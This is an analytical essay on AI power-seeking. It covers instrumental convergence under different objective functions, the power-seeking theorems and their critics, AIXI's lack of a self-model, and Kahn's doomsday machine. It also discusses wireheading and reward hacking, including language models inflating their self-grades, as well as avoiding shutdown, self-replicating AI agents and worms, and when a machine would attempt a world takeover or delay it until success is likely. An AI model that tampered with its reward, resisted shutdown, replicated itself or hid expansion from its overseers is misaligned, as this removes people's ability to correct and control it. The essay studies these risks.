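Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers defined, so more computing power would not make it act on anything outside the game. This is true of chess engines, and Omohundro's example is misleading if it makes us picture an ordinary engine on a bigger computer. But he was talking about systems that pursue goals by acting in the world. If a robot can predict the effects of physical actions and its goal is to win as many actual games as possible, its search space already includes actions that affect its power switch.

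### The shape of the objective

How much a machine gains from extra resources depends on its objective. If its utility is U = n, where n is the number of paperclips, the billionth paperclip is worth as much as the first, so the machine always prefers more. It has a reason to obtain another tonne of steel whenever the steel yields more paperclips than the machine gives up to get it.

Capping the utility function may not prevent unbounded expansion, even though a cap such as U = min(n, 1000) gives no credit for any paperclip after the thousandth. Bostrom shows why with an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. The agent can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so after making them it can keep using extra resources to verify their number and quality. Each check is worth much less than the one before, but the agent will continue as long as no other action has a higher expected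 utility.

Suppose the machine's goal is that 1,000 paperclips exist, with a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure. It has finished production, but there is a 1 per cent chance that it has failed, perhaps because it miscounted or some paperclips are defective. Each check, including any repairs, cuts the chance of failure tenfold. If checking uses up no utility, another check always raises expected utility, even though the twentieth adds only 9 × 10⁻²². The table shows what happens if each check instead reduces utility by 0.0001.

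| Check | Chance of failure afterwards | Gain from the check | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.0089 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.0008 |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 | −0.00001 |

The machine stops after two checks, because the third would gain only 0.00009. Even a tiny penalty per check stops it fairly soon. If the penalty were a billionth of the goal's value, it would stop after seven checks.

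A person who has counted 1,000 paperclips twice has better things to do than count them again, but a machine with only one goal may have no other use for its time, for steel, or for the rest of the Earth. Once it has almost certainly achieved that goal, it loses nothing by its own measure if it uses more resources to become more certain. A narrow goal can therefore lead to expansion even if it is capped, unless the designers penalise the use of resources.

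The assumption that every check cuts the risk tenfold is generous, because checks that all rely on the same faulty camera will repeat the same mistake. But a machine with free resources would then have a reason to build different cameras, and it could also guard against accidents and thieves. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that a system can protect itself by spreading copies over a wide area, so that losing one matters less. Bostrom argues that even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could use resources from the rest of the cosmos to calculate better plans for the planet and build stronger defences around it.

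A target that penalises both too many and too few paperclips, such as U = −|n − 1000|, removes the reason to make spares, since the 1,001st lowers the score. Much of the machine's behaviour then depends on which paperclips count. If n is the number in a particular box, the machine has a reason to guard the box, and if n is the number in the world, it has a reason to shut down every other paperclip factory. Omohundro makes a related point about his chess robot, which records its wins in an internal register. If its goal is to maximise the number in the register, it can increase the number without playing chess.

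A time limit is effective if it is short. If only the paperclips in the box at midnight count, the AI has no reason to start a project that would produce results only after midnight. A limit of a hundred years rules out far fewer projects.

Discounting, in which a paperclip t years from now counts for only γᵗ of one today, prevents slow expansion but allows fast expansion, even in the distant future. Bostrom argues that discounting reduces the present value of the resources used for a later space probe by the same factor as the present value of what the probe brings in. If γ is 0.99, an investment that uses one paperclip and returns two a year later is worth making today and will still be worth making in 500 years. An investment that returns two paperclips after a century is never worth making, because those two count for only about 0.73 of a paperclip when the investment is made.

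Haste can also be dangerous in itself. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's story of a system asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It gives tumours to every living person, because that is the fastest way to test its drugs.

The remaining option is to penalise resource use. If R is the quantity of resources used and c is the penalty per unit, the objective becomes U = n − cR. If each unit makes k paperclips, then U = (k − c)R, so the machine makes nothing if k is below c and expands without limit if k is above it. Better technology raises k, so a penalty that restrains the machine this year may not restrain it next year. A penalty works much better together with a cap, as in the checking example, but it only protects the resources that the designers remembered to include.

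### Several goods

An objective can also count several things, and the outcome then depends on how the objective combines them. Suppose a machine has 100 units of land to divide between two goods, a and b, and each unit of land produces one unit of either. If the machine maximises U = a + 1.01b, it gives all the land to b and none to a, even though the weights differ by only 1 per cent. This scores 101, while giving all the land to a would score 100.

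With a concave function, each additional unit of a good adds less than the one before. When one good has almost no land, a little more adds a lot to the total, so the machine moves land to it until the last unit adds the same amount in either use. If U = √a + 1.01√b, the best division is about 49.5 units for a and 50.5 for b, so the small difference in weights now produces only a small difference in land.

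Concavity leads the machine to balance the goods in its formula, but the sum of the square roots keeps growing as the land grows, so the machine still has a reason to acquire more. Concavity also does not protect goods that the formula leaves out. If the two goods are paperclips and thumbtacks, the machine will divide all the land between them and leave none for food.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

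*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines what most objectives have in common, rather than taking them one at a time. It does this for Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning. The model has a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to another (sometimes by chance), a reward for each state, and a discount rate γ. A policy is optimal if no other policy yields more discounted reward.

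Turner and colleagues define the power of a state by how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over a range of possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the highest value the agent can achieve starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s at the start, because the agent has no control over it. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

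Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, and the average reward there is 1/2. If the agent can instead choose between two states and stay in the better one, it gets the larger of two random numbers, which is 2/3 on average, so having another option gives it more power.

Turner and colleagues define what "most" objectives favour by shuffling a reward function, so that the same rewards go to different states. They prove that, under certain conditions, one action is optimal in at least as many shuffles as another if it leaves open a copy of everything the other leaves open, and perhaps more. For agents that maximise long-run average reward, this usually favours avoiding shutdown, because shutdown is only one of many states in which they could end up. In the video game Pac-Man without its usual score, dying at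 once leads to a single final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the guaranteed share of shuffles that favour avoiding shutdown from a half to three-quarters in a toy example. It suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

These results apply to optimal policies, which real agents rarely have. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you therefore have the power to win. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory to learned policies. Even optimal agents do not always seek power. In one small environment with random rewards, the action that leads to more power is optimal only a third of the time, because it is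 usually a detour.

Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that agents will accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They also state that they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power.

### Does the counting tell us about real agents?

Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about the agents people will build by shuffling rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swap the numbers, he becomes a robber. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, most of the shuffles make him a criminal. But this does not make him any more likely to rob her, because his values came from his upbringing, not from shuffling. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Their theorems are most informative about an agent whose objective we know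 nothing about.

Thorstad also proposes replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave, where it might count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there, so engineers could make agents safe by telling them about it. If a sophisticated agent would instead treat the sheep-counting states as much the same, then the number of states is not a good guide to what it would do.

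This is a strong objection to counting states, but it does not affect the direct argument about a known objective. A machine with U = n makes no paperclips while it is off or counting sheep, so it has a reason to avoid both, however many states we divide them into. However, the direct argument is less general than the theorems because we have to know the objective.

### What is useful and what agents pursue

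Bostrom argues that because resources would help an agent, the agent is likely to pursue them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that being a billionaire would help him too, but he won't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad adds that an agent might pursue power without pursuing enough to disempower humanity. Money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

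Both examples depend on the agent having other goals. Gallow has other uses for his time, and Thorstad's scruples are further goals. A machine with U = n has no scruples, and it has no use for time except to make paperclips. So these objections do little to show that a narrow, unbounded optimiser would be safe. They are much stronger against the claim that any highly capable AI would expand.

Thorstad thinks dramatically misaligned systems are also unlikely, because language models understand moral reasons. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, it said it would not and explained why. This is mild evidence about how such a model answers a direct question, but similar understanding did not stop the agents that attacked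 Hugging Face.

In his main, more formal argument, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He asks whether, given n available actions, she has a better than 1/n chance of choosing any particular one. He finds a bias towards actions that leave less to chance, preserve her desires or give her more choices later, but no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. Whenever two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each one.

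Many goals give an agent no reason to expand, or even a reason not to. One of Gallow's examples is a Sia who wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, so stopping to accumulate resources would delay her. Another wants only to destroy herself and can do so immediately. There is still a little convergence in the milk example, because the Sia has a reason to avoid being switched off until she delivers the milk, which takes perhaps half an hour. She has no reason to colonise space.

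The weak point is the assumption that Sia's desires are random. Gallow grants this to Bostrom for the sake of argument, but he suspects that a system trained for a task would be more likely to want to do that task than something arbitrary. Developers often ask for more of something, such as points, sales or correct answers. If a system adopted one of these as an uncapped final goal, extra resources would usually help. Goals that oppose expansion do not cancel this out, because a machine that fetches milk and stops would not restrain another that keeps expanding, though somebody would still have to build the one that expands.

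### When expansion pays

Among the objectives considered here, maximising a total with no upper limit gives a system the most persistent reason to expand. A capped goal gives a weaker reason, which is to reduce the remaining chance of failure. That reason disappears once another check would do more harm than good to the goal. A short deadline removes most of the reason to expand, provided that nothing after the deadline counts towards the goal.

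Bostrom notes that even an agent with a reason to expand may not find it worthwhile if it has no easy way to acquire resources and turn them into something useful, or if it has rivals of similar power. An agent that arrives late may find that others have already taken everything within reach. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) likewise concludes that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

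How likely a takeover must be to succeed before a machine would attempt it depends on the machine's objective. Suppose a machine can either cooperate with people and make a million paperclips, or try to seize control of the world's industry, which would yield 10¹⁵ paperclips if it succeeded and none if it failed. If its utility U equals the number of paperclips n, the attempt is worthwhile when the chance of success is above one in a billion. With U = √n, the chance has to be above about one in 32,000. If the goal is capped at 1,000 paperclips and cooperation has only a 0.01 per cent chance of failure, seizing control has to succeed more than 99.99 per cent of the time.

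A weak machine with an uncapped linear goal might therefore make a hopeless attempt that people could notice and stop, unless it expected a better chance later. A capable one might wait until it was likely to succeed.

To expand, the machine must also represent the world outside its original task and be able to act on it. A software agent with a cloud computing budget and permission to run programs can do this to some extent, since it can rent more machines. It would still need a way to turn the extra computing power into progress towards its goal, and the people paying for the machines would have to either not notice the expansion or be unable to stop it.

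## How much self-knowledge a dangerous system needs

A non-reflective optimiser that can act on the world outside its task can also damage its own processors and power supply. Without a self-model, it might do so, or let someone switch it off, before it has done much harm to anything else. That would be some protection, but computer worms have no self-model either, and in 2003 one infected most of the machines vulnerable to it within ten minutes.

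### An agent outside its own world

The best-studied example of a powerful agent without a self-model is AIXI, the ideal reward-maximiser from which Armstrong's argument for the orthogonality thesis starts. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised it. At each step AIXI sends out an action a and receives an observation o and a reward r. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give its rule for choosing the action at step k, where m is the last step that counts:

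aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The rule is easiest to read from right to left. Each q is a program that could be generating everything AIXI experiences. The last sum covers only the programs that would output exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ in response to the actions a₁ to aₘ. The length of a program in bits is ℓ(q), and every extra bit halves its weight. AIXI uses these weights to calculate the expected reward of each plan, assuming it will choose the best action at every later step. It then takes the first action of the best plan. No computer could do this, because there are infinitely many programs and some of them never finish running.

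*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think he is inside the game. AIXI's decision rule has no term for the machine that does the calculating, and it assumes that AIXI will still be choosing at the last step, m. AIXI also cannot include itself among its hypotheses, because it considers only worlds that a computer could simulate, and no computer can simulate AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that this also causes problems with other agents. If the world contains a second AIXI, the first one's hypotheses don't include the true world.

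*Anvil Problem* quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that AIXI would at some point drop an anvil on its own head just to see what happens. *The Problem with AIXI* argues that even if a scanner reported the state of AIXI's transistors to it, the agent could learn all about its hardware without recognising what serious damage to that hardware would mean.

The anvil prediction is plausible but unproven. AIXI can represent a world in which the buttons stop working after a certain event and the reward is zero from then on. If light knocks to its casing had always led to lower rewards, the short programs that fit this pattern might also predict that an anvil would be disastrous. AIXI would have more difficulty with damage that changed its choices, because none of its hypotheses allow anything to interfere with how it chooses.

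Any caution it did learn would be fragile, because whether it avoids or seeks death depends on where its designers set zero on the reward scale. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) shows that, for an agent of this kind, death is equivalent to a state with zero reward. If rewards run from 0 to 1, nothing is worse than death. Subtracting 1 from every reward, giving a range of −1 to 0, makes death at least as good as any alternative, and an agent that knows its environment will seek it. The subtraction doesn't change which action is best among those that keep the agent alive equally long.

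A self-model is hard to add to the theory. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own program and can take either 5 dollars or 10. It looks for proofs about what each choice would bring. Given enough time, it can prove that if it takes the 10 it will get nothing, so it takes the 5. The statement it proved is then true, because "it takes the 10" is false and in logic a false statement implies anything. The agent ends up 5 dollars worse off by acting on a valid proof.

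Wyeth and Hutter studied a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions by the same methods as everything else. They proved that when an adversary picks its actions, it can fail to learn even a world that just repeats its last action. With a technical correction to its probabilities, it learns any deterministic world. They don't know how it would behave if it picked its own actions, and they note that others had usually assumed, without proof, that this version fails.

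Engineers do not have to solve these problems to keep a machine running. A robot vacuum cleaner has no general idea of itself, but it returns to its charger when its battery is low because its designers gave it a rule for that. AIXI's blindness to itself is therefore weak evidence that a real system would destroy itself. A practical machine may have a few such rules, or habits from training, that protect it from common dangers but not from unusual ones.

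### Seizing the reward

An agent that maximises a reward signal may also stop doing its task if it finds a way to control the signal. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) observes that such an agent may have an incentive to alter the program that computes its reward. Researchers call this behaviour wireheading, after 1950s experiments in which rats with electrodes in their pleasure centres compulsively stimulated themselves instead of seeking food.

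*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) classes wireheading as a special kind of reward hacking. The boat that circled in the lagoon was an example of ordinary reward hacking, because the game counted its points correctly but the points were a poor measure of racing. To wirehead, the boat would have had to change the recorded score directly.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent cannot rule out wireheading by learning more about what people want. Suppose people send a robot a reward whenever a room is clean. The robot may conclude that they want a clean room, or that the sending of the reward is what matters. Both ideas fit every reward it has received. It could tell them apart only by taking over the signal and checking whether the reward arrives. If it does,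 the robot will have confirmed the second idea by wireheading.

Africa and Ting produced a simple form of wireheading in two small language models. The models did a task and then graded their own work, and in one condition the grade was the reward. When Llama-3.1-8B summarised news articles in that condition, its reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1 while its measured accuracy was about 0.05. With an outside measure as the reward, accuracy was about 0.20. The models also overrated their summaries when their grades had no effect on the reward, but by much less (0.55 on average, against 0.92). A model doesn't need to understand that it is being trained for this to happen, because training strengthens high grades either way. A system can also wirehead and keep working, as the other model, Mistral-7B, did when it inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about three-quarters of the answers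 right.

Whether wireheading would stop an agent from expanding depends on whether the agent knows it can lose the signal. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* describes an AIXI-like agent with a "delusion box", which lets it replace whatever it observes, including its reward. If r is the average reward the agent expects without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1, it will start using the box at the latest when it thinks the probability that the box works is above 1/(2 − r). For an agent that expects 0.5, this is two-thirds. Once it uses the box, it has no reason to acquire anything more, because it gets the maximum reward at every step and nothing in this version of the model can harm it.

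Ring and Orseau then make the agent's program part of the world, so the world can change it and the agent can lose the box. In the case they work out, the program can only stay as it is or turn into a simple one that always gets zero reward. The agent then does best by behaving exactly like one whose sole aim is to preserve its own code. They present this as an argument rather than a general theorem, based on the idea that an agent that already has the maximum reward can gain only by having it for longer.

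How much a system gains by guarding its reward signal depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose it receives one unit of reward a year, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that someone permanently stops the reward. If it counts all future rewards equally, it can expect about 100 units. Cutting the annual risk to 0.1 per cent would raise that to about 1,000, which is a strong reason to guard the signal. A system that counts only the next day's reward would gain less than 0.003 per cent from the same precaution.

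*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) suggests that stable wireheading could plausibly require control over all existing infrastructure. That is believable for an agent that looks centuries ahead, understands how people might interfere and has a fair chance of stopping them. Such an agent would resemble the machine that never finishes checking its thousand paperclips. An agent that did not know it could be switched off would simply keep receiving its maximum reward until someone switched it off. In this case a lack of self-knowledge makes a system safer. But wireheading would not protect against a machine whose goal is real paperclips rather than a signal, because a false count would not make any paperclips.

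### Copying without understanding

AIXI needs a self-model because it has only one body and cannot survive losing it. A system with thousands of copies can keep running after losing most of them, and making copies requires very little self-knowledge.

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build another like itself. A machine containing a full description of itself seems to need a description of that description too, and so on for ever. Von Neumann's machine avoids this by using one description twice. It first follows the description as instructions to build a new machine, then copies the description without interpreting it and gives the copy to the new machine. He designed such an automaton in detail for an imaginary grid of cells, each with 29 possible states. The automaton contains a complete account of its own structure but never uses it to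 predict anything, so it could not foresee that something was about to destroy it.

Computer worms are a real-world example of the same idea. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one that reached perhaps 6,000 computers, or a tenth of the internet, although both figures were rough guesses. It contained no instructions to destroy anything. The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy, but about one time in seven the new copy kept running anyway, and copies piled up until the machines were too slow to use.

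Slammer, also called Sapphire, was much faster. It started to spread on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft database software, although a patch had been available since the previous July. The worm was 376 bytes long. Each copy sent itself to random internet addresses as quickly as its host's connection allowed, without waiting for a reply, and had no way of telling whether an attempt had worked.

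In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half-hour, which they regarded as a minimum. They estimated that infections doubled every 8.5 seconds (±1 second) in the first minute. At that rate, growing from one host to 75,000 would take about 16.2 doublings (log₂ 75,000), or about 138 seconds.

One of their figures needs a correction, or at least a footnote. They treat the doubling time as equivalent to a rate of 7 new infections per host per minute, apparently because 60 seconds divided by 7 is about 8.6 seconds. But if each new copy starts infecting others immediately, growth at that rate is continuous and the population doubles every 5.9 seconds (60 × ln 2 / 7). The table shows that this makes little difference overall.

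| Assumption | Time to spread |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 8.5 seconds, to 75,000 hosts | 138 seconds |
| Doubling every 7.5 to 9.5 seconds, to 75,000 hosts | 121 to 154 seconds |
| Continuous growth at 7 infections per host per minute, to 75,000 hosts | 96 seconds |
| Doubling every 8.5 seconds at first, slowing as uninfected hosts run out, to 90 per cent of 75,000 | 165 seconds |
| Moore and colleagues' estimate of the real spread, to over 90 per cent | within 10 minutes |

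The fourth row uses the standard logistic model, in which growth falls in proportion to the share of vulnerable hosts that remain, because more attempts hit machines that already have the worm. This adds less than half a minute to the simple calculation. Moore and colleagues found that the model fitted the early data extremely well and then failed abruptly, because the copies had filled the available bandwidth and some networks had shut down under the load. Slammer slowed down mostly because of congestion it had caused itself. Early on, the average copy tried about 4,000 addresses a second. The total levelled off at a little over 55 million a second after about three minutes, and if all 75,000 hosts were active by then, each was trying only about 730.

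The worm had no destructive payload either. Its traffic alone led to cancelled flights, cash machine failures and interference with elections. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same researchers, adds that data-entry terminals for emergency calls failed in Bellevue, Washington. Nicholas Weaver, one of Moore's co-authors, told the San Diego Supercomputer Center that a slightly larger version could have erased the hard drives of infected machines.

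A large population of copies can compensate for a defect that no individual copy could detect. Slammer's author made two mistakes in the random number generator, so any one copy could reach only part of the internet. This hardly mattered, because the copies started from different points and together covered all of it.

### Language models that copy themselves

An AI system that copied itself could in principle become as numerous as a computer worm while also having some ability to solve problems. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying, without human supervision, a complete working copy of its model, code and supporting software on other machines. To do this, an agent has to know what it consists of, but this knowledge can be as mechanical as the description that von Neumann's self-reproducing machine carries of itself.

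The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses 86 tasks to measure the skills a model needs to replicate itself. The tasks, described in *RepliBench*, cover obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's own files, installing a copy on another computer and keeping it running there. The five models in the original test succeeded at many individual tasks but did not pose a credible threat. They had trouble with companies' identity checks and with keeping copies running for long. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the success rate on its self-replication evaluations rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025.

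A score of 60 per cent doesn't show how often a model would succeed outside the laboratory, because UK AISI tests the component skills separately, in a sealed environment with simulated payment companies and cloud providers. A system with a 60 per cent chance at each of four independent stages would complete all four only about 13 per cent of the time. The best models of 2025 were also weaker at the later stages than at the early ones, and UK AISI says that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate, or that it would try to unprompted. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute's judgement that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". That judgement dates from 2025 and may not stay true for long, given a twelvefold rise in two years.

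An agent that can copy itself will not necessarily do so excessively. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) argues that a success rate cannot capture the risk of uncontrolled copying, and uses a score that is high only if an agent both replicates and takes more resources than it should. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* includes a scenario in which an automatic process keeps shutting services down, to see whether agents respond by copying themselves. This scenario comes closer to testing for a self-model, because an agent that copies itself in response to a shutdown must at least connect the shutdown with its own operation.

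The most worrying result comes from *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), which tested a complete worm rather than separate skills. Researchers released the worm, which was driven by a language model, from a single machine into an isolated virtual network. It spread across different kinds of computer, although the model was small enough to run on one graphics processor. Single attempts often failed, but other copies kept trying until one succeeded. If each attempt had a 10 per cent chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 88 per cent. Real attempts are less independent, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The test network also lacked the defenders who would look for the worm on a real network.

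### Zeros in memory, and a model that writes a program

Two thought experiments suggest that a system without a self-model could threaten everyone. In one, a program that models only memory looks for ways to set more of a computer's memory to 0, and does nothing else. After filling its own share with zeros, it finds a security flaw by chance and starts zeroing other programs' memory. It then happens to use the network connection, finds that certain messages bring back replies full of zeros, and floods other computers with traffic to get more of them. Eventually it produces radiation that kills all life on Earth.

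The first steps could happen, and the damage would be like that of the Slammer worm. But the program's own code is also in memory. Suppose it occupies 100 of a million blocks, and the program clears blocks at random. The chance that it clears a tenth of the memory without erasing any of its own code is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003 per cent. A programmer could stop the program from erasing itself by adding one line that tells it which blocks to leave alone, so a system may need very little self-knowledge to survive the most common accident.

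The later steps rely on luck. They are usually defended by comparison with evolution, a simple, blind process that has produced very complicated things, but evolution worked on enormous numbers of varied copies for billions of years and kept the ones that survived. The zero-setting program makes no copies of itself, and only the extra zeros preserve its lucky discoveries. To get from network traffic to deadly radiation in less than geological time, it would need to predict the effects of its actions in the world, and it would then no longer be the simple program in the story.

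*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* is harder to dismiss. It describes a language model that is brilliant at answering questions but has no wants, no memory between answers and no concept of itself as a particular thing in the world. A user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a few lines of code that would prompt a language model for ideas, prompt it again for programs to carry them out, and run every program. The model suggests this because it is a good answer. If the user ran the code, some of the resulting programs might improve the others, spread over the local computers and turn into a capable agent with paperclips as its goal.

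A component can lack a self-model and still propose something dangerous. A good search for plans will find some that involve building agents, because agents are good at getting things done. In the story, the user reads the code and declines to run it, but many people now let software run a model's code automatically.

Yet the system in the story acquires a self-model before it becomes formidable, so the story does not show that a dangerous system can do without self-knowledge. The original model guesses the wrong command for calling itself. The swarm of programs that follows examines the computers it is running on and keeps records of its own parts, and one branch that is much better coordinated than the rest shuts the others down. Every step also has to work, and even in the story the code might crash. The more plausible lesson is that leaving a self-model out of the original system gives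 little protection if that system can write another one that has it.

An easier way for a system to survive without any self-knowledge is to be useful. In a later version of the story, the model only gives advice, and people build what it recommends. They would also maintain its servers and pay its electricity bill. The model doesn't need to foresee its own shutdown as long as nobody wants to shut it down.

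### Where blind replication stops

A worm can spread only to machines that have the weakness it exploits, so its speed determines how soon it runs out of hosts but has little effect on how many there are. Slammer depended on one flaw in one family of software. Code Red, a worm of 2001, spread more slowly, doubling only every 37 minutes, but it infected over 359,000 machines, probably more than Slammer did.

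Repair can also end an outbreak, provided it is faster than the copying. An infection dies out when the average copy makes fewer than one new copy before someone removes it. If b is the number of new infections each copy causes per minute, T the number of minutes it lasts and s the share of the original targets that are still vulnerable, the condition is

b × T × s < 1

To stop Slammer at its early rate of 7 new infections per copy per minute, with every target still vulnerable, defenders would have had to remove the average copy within 8.6 seconds. If removal took an hour, they would have had to patch 99.8 per cent of the vulnerable machines in advance. Many sites began blocking its traffic within an hour, but Moore and colleagues conclude that this did not limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. Patching and blocking did prevent Slammer from sustaining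 that level of infection.

A fixed program cannot respond when people patch the vulnerability it exploits, and this was the most important limit on the 376-byte worm of 2003. A worm that uses a language model may be able to look for another vulnerability, which weakens that limit. But the model makes the worm much larger. Each copy needs a computer that can run the model, or access to one elsewhere, and far fewer machines can provide that than could hold 376 bytes.

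Every copy also needs electricity, working networks and replacement parts. The Slammer worm congested the connections it was spreading through, and a worm that disabled power stations would switch off its own hosts. A system would have to know what its machines need, and secure it against opposition, to outlast the people who maintain them. It is hard to see how it could do that without a detailed self-model. It needs much less self-knowledge to disrupt hospitals and banks for a few days, because they cannot easily do without their computers and will try to keep them running.

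## Systems built to destroy

The Slammer worm caused its damage by accident, and a paperclip maximiser would destroy the world only as a means to more paperclips. Someone could also make destruction the goal. For this to end in disaster, somebody has to want the destruction, obtain a capable enough system, keep it working towards that goal and get past whatever defences there are. (Training can also produce destructive attitudes that nobody intended, which is a separate problem.)

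States considered automatic destruction decades before anyone had a capable AI system, and the best-known proposal needed almost no intelligence.

### Kahn's doomsday machine

In *The Arms Race and Some of Its Hazards* (1960), the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn imagined a $10 billion device that could destroy the Earth. It would sit thousands of feet underground, connected to a computer with sensors all over the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set off the device and kill everyone, including whoever ordered the attack. *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (Air Force Magazine, 2014) notes that Kahn opposed the thinking behind such a machine, although many critics have attacked him as if he had recommended it.

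Like a thermostat, the machine is not an optimiser. It matters here because its designers would leave out reflection on purpose.

Kahn wrote that a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. He thought a doomsday machine would probably do better than any other deterrent on the first five. An enemy could hardly destroy it before it went off, and no leader could lose her nerve or take pity at the last moment. It would also be simple enough for anyone to understand, and cheap compared with existing weapons. An accident would be less likely than with the missile and bomber forces of the time, though Kahn still considered the risk too high.

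The machine can't be controlled well enough. If deterrence broke down, it would kill too many people and "kill them too automatically". Kahn thought that giving political leaders a switch wouldn't solve this, because he doubted that any major power would spend billions to give a few individuals that sort of power over the whole world.

Kahn thought the United States and its allies could reluctantly contemplate 100 or 200 million deaths if deterrence failed. The failure of a doomsday machine would have killed everyone, which was then about three billion people. Counting only expected deaths, the machine would be better than a deterrent whose failure would kill 200 million only if it were at least about 15 times less likely to fail. Many people would reject it even then, because nobody would be left to recover.

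Kahn also described a "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine" to deter lesser provocations. Its owners would keep the computer well informed about world affairs and publish a detailed list of acts forbidden to the Soviet Union. The Soviets would rush to publish their own list, and the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side from building a doomsday machine. Even if only one side had such a machine, no list could cover every case unambiguously, and the first disagreement about what a rule meant would end the world.

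### The appeal of a machine that cannot reconsider

Kahn called the reasoning behind such machines the rationality of irrationality. It can be rational to commit yourself to a threat that would be irrational to carry out if it failed. He illustrated this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by convincing the other that she is irrevocably committed to going straight, unless the other driver has done the same. A leader whose country has just been destroyed may gain nothing by destroying the attacker's. If the attacker expects her to realise this, her threat is weak. Leaving the retaliation to a machine that cannot reconsider makes the threat stronger.

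How much stronger depends on the stakes. Suppose an attacker gains G if there is no retaliation and loses L if there is, and puts the probability of retaliation at r. The attack is not worth making if

r > G / (G + L)

If L is 99 times G, any probability of retaliation above 1 per cent is enough to deter an attacker who reasons this way, so a machine that raises r from 50 to 100 per cent makes no difference. Kahn seems to have thought something similar. *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010) quotes his view that a small risk of utter destruction may deter nations better than the certainty of lesser damage. Automation is more valuable when the attacker hopes to kill the leaders before they can respond, because without it r could fall close to zero.

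In two years of briefings, Kahn found that nearly everyone rejected the doomsday machine, apart from some scientists and engineers who cared too much about maximising deterrence. He thought the superpowers would not build one, mainly because both had much to lose. He worried more about a state that was rich and technically competent but desperate or ambitious enough to gamble everything, like Germany in 1933. Such a state could use the machine as a shield while it attacked its neighbours, without wanting the world to end. Kahn's main candidate was China, which, as Wohlstetter notes, turned out better than Kahn feared.

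Kahn could also imagine a country in a crisis desperately wanting such a machine, but he expected the crisis to be over before anyone could build one. This is less reassuring for software, because a state whose armed forces already used AI agents might be able to remove the requirement for human approval in minutes.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, is the usual example of a real doomsday machine. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes it as a backup communication system that uses special missiles to transmit launch orders directly to silos, bypassing the rest of the chain of command.

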